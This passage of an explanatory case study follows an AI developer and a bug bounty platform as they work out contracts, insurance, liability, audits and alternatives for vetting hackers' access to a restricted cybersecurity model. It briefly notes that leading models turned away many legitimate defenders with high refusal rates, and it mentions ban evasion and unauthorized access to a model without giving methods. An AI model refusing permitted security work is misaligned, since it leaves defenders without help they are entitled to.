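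AI exclusions are a newer problem. Jones Day (2026) reports that the organisation whose standard forms many US insurers use has introduced an optional exclusion from general liability policies for losses arising from generative AI. The definition quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes models that create code, so the exclusion would probably apply to Marlow's model. Fenwick, a law firm, says that insurers are also narrowing cyber and technology errors policies, sometimes by changing definitions instead of adding an obvious exclusion. A company with several policies could then have a loss that none of them covers. However, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a prediction that some insurers will charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it.

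No insurer appears to offer standard cover for deliberate misuse of an AI model by someone the policyholder approved. Quarry might be able to insure against its own mistakes in approving people, but Marlow should not rely on that cover unless the insurer confirms it in writing.

> Quarry will keep at least $3 million of professional liability insurance that expressly covers mistakes in approving users of AI models. It will give Marlow the full policy and 30 days' notice of any change.

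The lawyer asks for the full policy because a one-page certificate may not list the exclusions. She also keeps the bond. If Quarry wrongly told its insurer that it interviewed every hunter, the insurer might refuse to pay in the cases that Marlow worries about most.

### What hunters agree to

Marlow has no contract with the hunters, so Quarry must pass some duties down to them. Bugcrowd already does this with its service providers, who must accept the terms it has agreed with its own customers. It is up to the provider to ask for a copy, and Bugcrowd assumes that a provider who doesn't ask already knows the terms. That would be a poor way to inform 2,000 people, so Marlow's lawyer wants each hunter to see a short version before the first login:

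> The hunter will test only systems they have permission to test, will not share the login, and will keep the model's findings confidential. Marlow may record the hunter's requests. Quarry may give Marlow the hunter's name if either company reasonably suspects misuse. Marlow may enforce these terms directly.

She decides not to copy everything developers demand of professional firms. For instance, OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* prohibit subcontractors from using personal email or unapproved services for confidential data, but a hunter working alone may have only a personal email address and laptop.

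Quarry will lose some hunters because they will refuse to let Marlow record their requests. The clause also won't recover much money from most hunters. It is useful mainly because it lets Marlow examine the logs, learn the hunter's name and withdraw access without a long argument over its right to do so.

### Records, warnings and suspension

Morgan Lewis recommends keeping logs of an autonomous system's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of human approvals. Marlow already has the hunters' prompts, and Quarry has the approvals and the hunters' names. If Quarry lost the list of names or went bankrupt, Marlow would have only numbers that it couldn't match to people, so the lawyer has Quarry deposit an encrypted copy of the list with an independent law firm.

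> Both companies will keep their records for three years. Quarry will tell Marlow within 24 hours about any complaint or suspicion that an approved hunter has committed a crime or misused the model, even if Quarry doubts it. Either company may suspend a hunter immediately, and each will act on the other's request within one hour. The hunter may reply within five days.

Quarry would need someone on call at night and on weekends. Honest hunters will sometimes lose access because of a mistaken or malicious complaint, so they have a right to reply. Marlow may also inspect Quarry's files twice a year and after any serious incident. This is more than the single yearly inspection allowed to customers under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, but close to what Bugcrowd demands of its own service providers.

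The duty to warn Marlow is weakest when a warning would expose Quarry's own breach. Suppose Quarry discovers that it skipped the checks on a hunter who has misused the model. If it says nothing, it has a one-in-four chance of losing its $1 million bond, an expected loss of $250,000. If it reports the misuse, it will certainly lose the bond. Halving the forfeiture for self-reported breaches would not be enough, because a certain loss of $500,000 is still worse than an expected loss of $250,000. The lawyer therefore reduces the forfeiture to $200,000 for a breach that Quarry reports within 24 hours. Quarry's incentive to do the checks is almost as strong as before, since its expected loss in the cases it discovers falls only from $250,000 to $200,000, and Marlow hears about more of those cases. Quarry might still stay quiet for fear of bad publicity.

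Quarry's insurance could also limit what Quarry can say when it warns Marlow. Coalition's policyholders must not admit liability without their insurer's consent, and other insurers may have similar rules. The warning should therefore describe what happened and leave out any apology.

### Dividing responsibility by control

Quarry's lawyer complains that the draft gives Quarry many duties and Marlow hardly any. If a hunter made an obviously criminal request and the model helped write ransomware, Quarry could have to pay for the failure of Marlow's safeguards.

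AI developers' standard terms protect the developer. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's commercial customers must cover its legal costs and any damages when a claim arises from their inputs or from use that breaks its rules. Anthropic also limits its liability for services in beta or preview to $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less. A developer that attached similar terms to a restricted model could make the platform pay for bad approvals while owing almost nothing itself if its safeguards were inadequate.

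Morgan Lewis advises companies to compare their indemnities and insurance requirements with each party's actual control over credentials, configuration, monitoring and the response to incidents. The two lawyers divide the risks on that basis:

| What goes wrong | Who could have prevented it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quarry skips a check or hides a complaint | Quarry | Quarry, up to $3 million, or without limit if it acted knowingly |
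| A suspended hunter returns under a new number | Quarry | Quarry, up to $3 million |
| The model obeys a request that its safeguards should have blocked | Marlow | Marlow |
| Marlow ignores an alert or a request to suspend someone | Marlow | Marlow, for the harm after its deadline |
| A properly checked hunter misuses the model, and the safeguards had no reason to stop it | Neither company | The hunter, then Marlow for whatever the hunter can't pay |

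Marlow accepts the risk in the last row because it built the model, earns money from it and decided to release it. Quarry still bears some of that risk through its reputation.

Marlow also makes a promise of its own:

> Marlow will maintain the model's safeguards and act on serious alerts within four hours. Quarry is not liable for losses that Marlow would have prevented by doing so. If both companies contributed to a loss, the arbitrator will divide it according to how much each contributed.

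Suppose Quarry fails to search its complaint files and approves the hunter who attacks the hospital. Marlow's monitoring raises an alert on Monday evening, but nobody suspends the hunter until Thursday. The investigation and the settlement cost $3 million, and the arbitrator finds that $1.2 million of this resulted from what the hunter did after Marlow's four hours had passed. Quarry owes $1.8 million, and its bank pays the first $1 million of that. Marlow bears the other $1.2 million and its own lost profit.

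This division costs Marlow money, and the two companies could still dispute who owes what, because investigators can't always tell which day's activity caused which damage. It also binds only Marlow and Quarry, so the hospital can still sue either of them, and so could its insurer after paying the hospital's claim.

### Small platforms and new hunters

Quarry can afford these terms, but a platform with $2 million in yearly income probably can't. If such a platform could get a guarantee of only $250,000, and one case in four were traced, the guarantee would add $62,500 to its expected loss and lower its threshold from 0.6% to about 0.27%. That is still nearly three times the level the economist thinks is right.

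Marlow shouldn't simply accept the smaller bond, since one badly chosen hunter can do as much damage through a small platform as through a large one. It could trace misuse more reliably, which would reduce the bond required, or approve or reject every hunter itself. A small platform can still supply evidence or refer applicants without holding any credentials. Large platforms would have an advantage in offering pass-through access, and the lack of competition might eventually hurt customers.

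Newcomers could suffer more. An unproven hunter may bring Quarry only $20 a year after the cost of checking reports. If Quarry expected to lose the bond after any misuse, it would reject such a hunter unless the probability of misuse was below 1 in 15,000. The probability for the economist's safest group is 1 in 5,000, so Quarry would reject even newcomers who are that safe, though each would be worth an expected $1,600 to society.

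Fault-based liability should prevent most of this, because Quarry doesn't lose the bond over a newcomer it checked properly. But Quarry's managers may fear that an arbitrator who has just heard about a hospital attack will find something wrong with any file. The lawyer therefore gives them another option:

> Quarry may send Marlow the complete file of any hunter it does not want to approve itself. If Marlow admits the hunter, Quarry is responsible only for the file's accuracy.

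If Quarry sent 200 files a year and each took an hour to read, one of Marlow's staff could handle them in five weeks. The same option helps hunters without certificates or a formal job in security. Neither company requires a degree, and a hunter with no past customers can offer references from open-source maintainers. Marlow could also ask these hunters to take a supervised test on its own systems. Marlow might still reject too many of them, but Quarry would no longer have a financial reason to make that decision for Marlow.

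Quarry accepts the fixed fee, the checks and the $3 million cap, and asks for a month to arrange the bank guarantee. Meanwhile, one of Marlow's managers points out that $400,000 a year would pay several employees to vet hunters directly, although they wouldn't have Quarry's complaint files. Before signing, she wants to know how Marlow would find out whether Quarry was doing the checks, and whether a simpler arrangement would work just as well.

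## Checking the platform's decisions and choosing an alternative

Marlow can't compare Quarry with a simpler arrangement until it knows how well Quarry chooses hunters. The draft contract lets Marlow inspect Quarry's files twice a year, and the economist plans how to use those inspections.

### Rechecking the files

At each visit, an outside reviewer picks 60 approved hunters at random and checks some of Quarry's vetting. For each one, she searches Quarry's complaint system for the hunter's name, calls a customer Quarry claims to have called, and asks the hunter how long the interview lasted.

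If Quarry had skipped a check on 5% of its approved hunters, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it had skipped a check on only 1%, the chance would be about 45%. Because the sample could easily miss a few hunters approved as a favour, the reviewer also reads every file in which Quarry made an exception.

Marlow pays her a flat fee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes protocols for outside assessors working inside the company, including conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a way to resolve disputes. Those assessors examine models and safeguards, not users, but Marlow needs similar rules, such as one against using a reviewer who hopes to get a job at Quarry.

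### Applications that should fail

The files show whether Quarry's staff did the checks. Marlow can find out whether the checks work by submitting test applications that Quarry ought to reject. In one, a cooperating customer files a fictional extortion complaint before the tester applies. In another, the tester's references don't recognise the name. In a third, someone whom Quarry has suspended applies again through a business account.

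There are modest precedents for checking the platform's decisions. OpenAI rewards researchers who find ways to manipulate its account trust signals or evade a ban, and CASE, Singapore's consumer association, uses mystery shoppers in an accreditation scheme for businesses.

Marlow's lawyer adds a contract clause that permits the tests. Quarry's named officer knows about them, but the staff who review applications don't. The testers are real people using their own documents, since using a forged passport would be a crime. Marlow disables any login that Quarry issues to them.

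Suppose Quarry would wrongly approve a fraction p of such applications. The chance that it makes no mistake in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 4.9% for 60 tests and 1.0% for 300. Dividing three by the number of tests gives almost the same answers. At $500 a test, 60 tests would cost $30,000 and 300 would cost $150,000. The larger amount is more than a third of Quarry's yearly fee.

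The tests have to be independent for this to work. Sending the same fictional complaint 60 times would mostly test one weakness, and a reviewer who recognised one fake might spot the rest. Marlow should vary the applications and spread them over several months.

A perfect result is also hard to achieve. A platform that wrongly approved only 1% of these applications would have a 55% chance of completing 60 tests without a mistake, and a 5% chance of completing 300. One mistake in 60 raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 8%, but it doesn't prove the platform is careless.

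### How many admitted hunters are bad

The share of admitted hunters who will misuse the model depends on the error rate, the number of applicants who would misuse it if admitted, and the number of honest applicants who get in. An error rate of 5% therefore does not mean that 5% of those admitted will misuse it.

Suppose 10,000 people apply, 2% of them are bad, and 5% of the bad applicants and 80% of the honest ones pass. Quarry would admit 10 of the 200 bad applicants and 7,840 of the 9,800 honest ones. About 0.13% of those admitted would be bad, slightly above the 0.1% admission threshold that the economist calculated for society.

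The 2% is a guess. The economist's earlier figures imply that about 0.1% of the hunters on Quarry's existing list would misuse the model, but he expects a worse mix once criminals hear that Quarry can get them a hacking model. The result changes a great deal with this guess:

| Bad share of applicants | Bad share of those admitted, if 5% of bad applicants pass | If 1% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.003% |
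| 2% | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.69% | 0.14% |

Marlow can measure the other two rates with test applications, but it can't measure the bad share that way, because it writes the tests. Rejected applicants never get the chance to misuse the model, so nobody learns which of them would have. Among those admitted, some misuse goes undetected, and the logs may not show what a hunter intended. The share can also change when a new model comes out or a rival tightens its rules.

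The calculation also assumes that real criminals are as easy to catch as Marlow's testers. Quarry would find nothing wrong with a criminal who had a clean record, polite references and a genuine passport. If half of the bad applicants were like this and that half all passed, Quarry would admit 105 bad applicants instead of 10, and they would make up 1.3% of everyone admitted. Quarry wouldn't catch these people by improving its paperwork, and Marlow's own staff would probably approve them too.

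### Honest hunters who are refused

A platform could pass all of these tests by rejecting every applicant. Suppose two platforms each admit 2 of the 200 bad applicants, but one admits 80% of the honest applicants and the other only 20%. They would get the same score in an audit that used only bad applications. But at the economist's figures of $2,000 in benefit per hunter and $2 million in harm per case of misuse, society gains about $11.7 million from the first and loses slightly from the second.

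Marlow therefore also submits 60 applications that should succeed. They include newcomers, people without certificates, and hunters from countries whose documents Quarry's staff rarely see. If Quarry refused 12 of them, the best estimate of its wrongful refusal rate would be 20%, plausibly between about 12% and 32%. The reviewer also reads a sample of real refusals and checks whether Quarry gave those hunters a reason.

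AI developers also make these mistakes. Around August, OpenAI apologised for an error in its verification process and removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. It let them reapply, although its general rule at the time allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Even approved users can find a model unhelpful. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes many defenders running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

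### Comparing routes and timing suspensions

If Marlow also admits some hunters directly, it can compare their behaviour with that of Quarry's hunters. Serious attacks would be too rare for a useful comparison, so Marlow counts confirmed violations of its rules, such as testing a system without permission. The model's alerts could help it find these violations. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI has GPT-6 Cyber check in with the company more often when a user requests something high-risk.

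Suppose 40 of Quarry's 2,000 hunters break a rule in a year, compared with 5 of 500 hunters whom Marlow vetted itself. The rates are 2% and 1%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in ten. The two groups may also differ in how much they use the model or how risky their work is. Marlow could reduce these differences by assigning new applicants to the two routes at random.

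A thief can steal even a well-chosen hunter's login, so Marlow also tests how quickly Quarry suspends accounts. It asks Quarry to suspend a test account at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and measures how long the login keeps working. It also checks whether an open session continues and whether the tester can return under a new number.

The slowest result matters more than the average. If 19 suspensions took 20 minutes each and one took 30 hours, the average would be under two hours, but a thief using the last account would have had access to the model for more than a day. Marlow should include the accounts of Quarry's staff and suppliers in these drills, since the Discord group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos included someone linked to a vendor, according to Fortune (2026).

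### Warning signs

Between audits, Marlow can watch for patterns in Quarry's monthly lists and records. Each pattern could have an innocent explanation, so Marlow should ask Quarry about it before making an accusation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals rise when sales targets are due | A new customer attracted more applicants | See whether the approval rate rose for similar applicants, not just the number |
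| Exceptions have no written reason | A reviewer had a good reason and forgot to record it | Ask the reviewer and the hunter separately |
| Quarry suspends very few hunters | The hunters are careful | Compare suspensions with complaints and alerts |
| High earners get approved more often | They have longer and better records | Compare high and low earners with similar complaints |
| Interview notes are nearly identical | Staff use a template | Call several of the hunters |

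### Vetting by the AI developer

Marlow's manager had suggested hiring people to vet the hunters directly. If the interview and calls take two and a half hours per hunter, vetting 2,000 hunters would take 5,000 hours, or most of a year for three reviewers. At the economist's $150 per hunter, this would cost $300,000. Marlow could spend the remaining $100,000 of Quarry's proposed fee on searches of Quarry's complaint files, at $50 a name. Marlow would have much the same evidence for the same money and make every decision itself, but would give up the $1 million bond and most of Quarry's liability.

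Large developers can vet far more people by automating the process. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using objective criteria and identity checks rather than manual decisions. OpenAI also warned that it may see less about who the user is and why they are making a request when access runs through another company's platform. This favors direct accounts, although an automated identity check would not reveal an extortion complaint in Quarry's files.

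Developers have commercial interests too. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn money from their restricted models, were considering going public. A developer may therefore want more users, or may favour large customers over independent hunters. OpenAI's rule that a purchase alone does not guarantee access reduces the influence of these interests a little.

A developer can also learn from its users' work. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared that they would be training their own competitors. According to Johnson, OpenAI later explained that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data to prevent misuse. Hunters whose income depends on finding a flaw first would have good reason to care how a developer uses their data.

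### A service operated by the platform

Of these options, only an operated service does much about criminals with clean records, because they never use the model themselves. It is also the most expensive option. Quarry would need 1,000 hours of analysts' time a week for all 2,000 hunters, which would cost about $2.3 million a year at $45 an hour.

Anthropic aims to review a managed service in about a week, so approval could be quick, but every request would then have to wait for an analyst. Quarry would still have an interest in pleasing productive hunters and the customers who pay it. Real platforms can also have ties to the developer. HackerOne's publicity, for example, names Anthropic as a customer that trusts it.

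### An accreditation body

CREST, an industry body, accredits cybersecurity companies once they have completed an audit of their quality processes, data handling and technical methods (CREST, 2026). Its complaints process also lets it investigate complaints about those companies later, which a one-time identity check doesn't allow.

In July, CREST opened applications for an accreditation covering the use of AI in penetration testing, and more than 50 members had already begun the process, according to Simpson (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists ten companies in the first group. The accreditation assesses firms, so it would help few of Quarry's independent hunters. It already helps firms that want more powerful access, because Anthropic accepts it as evidence from testing companies applying for its Red Team tier.

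CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures* lists an application fee, a joining fee and a yearly subscription for new members. The application fee covers the first assessment and one resubmission, so CREST receives it even if the company fails. CREST charges the joining fee, which ranges from £1,500 to £25,000 depending on the company's revenue, only once it approves the membership. It therefore earns more from a company it accepts than from one it rejects, which is a milder version of the problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors. But CREST also has a reputation to protect, and these fees are no evidence that it approves weak companies.

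### A non-profit or public body

A non-profit that vetted hunters for several developers would not need a large crowd of hunters in order to sell subscriptions. It would still need funding, and if developers paid it for each approval, it would have the same conflict of interest. No such body appears to exist for bug bounty hunters, so Marlow would have to help create one.

A public body might depend less on developers, but recent US experience shows other problems. In June, Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). A similar rule would exclude many hunters, because platforms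 recruit worldwide.

Outsiders have also found the process hard to follow. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that developers' partner lists would need explicit government approval, but a White House official said the government does not approve releases and that participation is voluntary. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that in August the government was sharing its framework only with participating companies, and it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner. An honest hunter would not know how to qualify or whom to ask about a refusal.

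A public body could instead supervise the organisations that do the vetting. Britain's Professional Standards Authority does this for registers of health and social care workers, and charges £15,602 to review a full application. A similar fee for a platform with 2,000 hunters would come to about £8 per hunter. The body would still have to test the platform's decisions as well as review its paperwork.

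| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Main conflict of interest | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting by the AI developer | About $300,000 for Marlow, plus records from Quarry | Days per applicant if automated; most of a year for Marlow's whole list | Sales, and the value of users' data | Potentially thousands of individuals |
| Operated service | About $2.3 million a year for 2,000 hunters | About a week for Anthropic's approval, then a queue | Pressure to please hunters and customers | As many requests as analysts can handle |
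| Accreditation body | Fees paid by each firm | Depends on the assessment | Income from the firms it accepts | Mostly firms |
| Non-profit or public body | Depends on who funds it | Slow to create; reviews may also be slow | Funders' wishes or political pressure | Potentially wide, unless it excludes foreigners |

### What Marlow decides

Marlow starts with 500 hunters from the list. Quarry checks each one and recommends whether to approve them. Marlow's own reviewers also examine the evidence, and they make the final decision before they see Quarry's recommendation. Test applications go through both reviews.

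Because both companies judge the same applicants, Marlow can compare them without knowing how many applicants are bad. If Quarry wrongly approves half as many bad test applications as Marlow does, it should let in about half as many real criminals of the same kinds, whether they make up 0.2% of applicants or 10%. Deciding whether either company is good enough still requires the economist's guess at how many applicants are bad.

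Quarry will take over the final decisions only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It makes no wrongful approval in 75 varied tests, or no more than one in 120.
- It approves at least 42 of the 60 test applications that should succeed.
- It completes every test suspension within the hour that the contract allows.
- It does at least as well as Marlow's reviewers, at no greater total cost.

The economist chose 75 tests because that is the smallest number that, if Quarry makes no mistakes, keeps the upper estimate of the share of bad users at 0.1%. This assumes that 2% of applicants are bad and 80% of honest ones pass. If 4% of applicants were bad, he would need about 155 tests. Giving Quarry a second chance after one mistake lowers the certainty of the result slightly below 95%, but without it a good platform could fail through bad luck.

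If Marlow's reviewers do well enough but Quarry's do not, Quarry will keep supplying evidence and Marlow will make the decisions. If neither company's reviewers do well enough, no hunter will get direct access.

None of these tests would catch a criminal with a clean record, so Marlow also removes the hunters' access to the tool that builds working attacks. Quarry's analysts will run it for hunters who have permission to test a particular target. Handling 100 requests a week would take 25 hours of an analyst's time instead of 25 analysts.

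Marlow will withdraw the role immediately if Quarry knowingly signs a false list, hides a serious complaint or sells access. If Quarry makes two wrongful approvals in any 60 tests, or is late to suspend someone without a good reason, new approvals will stop until it fixes the problem and passes another round of tests. A platform with a true error rate of 1% would make two or more mistakes in 60 tests about one time in eight, so Marlow shouldn't end the arrangement on that result alone. If Quarry starts refusing too many honest hunters, Marlow will take back those decisions and leave Quarry the rest of the role.

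Quarry might doubt that Marlow would cut off hundreds of honest hunters. The lawyer therefore changes the contract so that withdrawal releases the encrypted list of names, and adds a line to the hunters' terms allowing the release. Marlow can then move hunters to direct accounts, starting with those its own reviewers have approved. It plans to test the move with 20 volunteers in the first year, while Quarry is still there to help.
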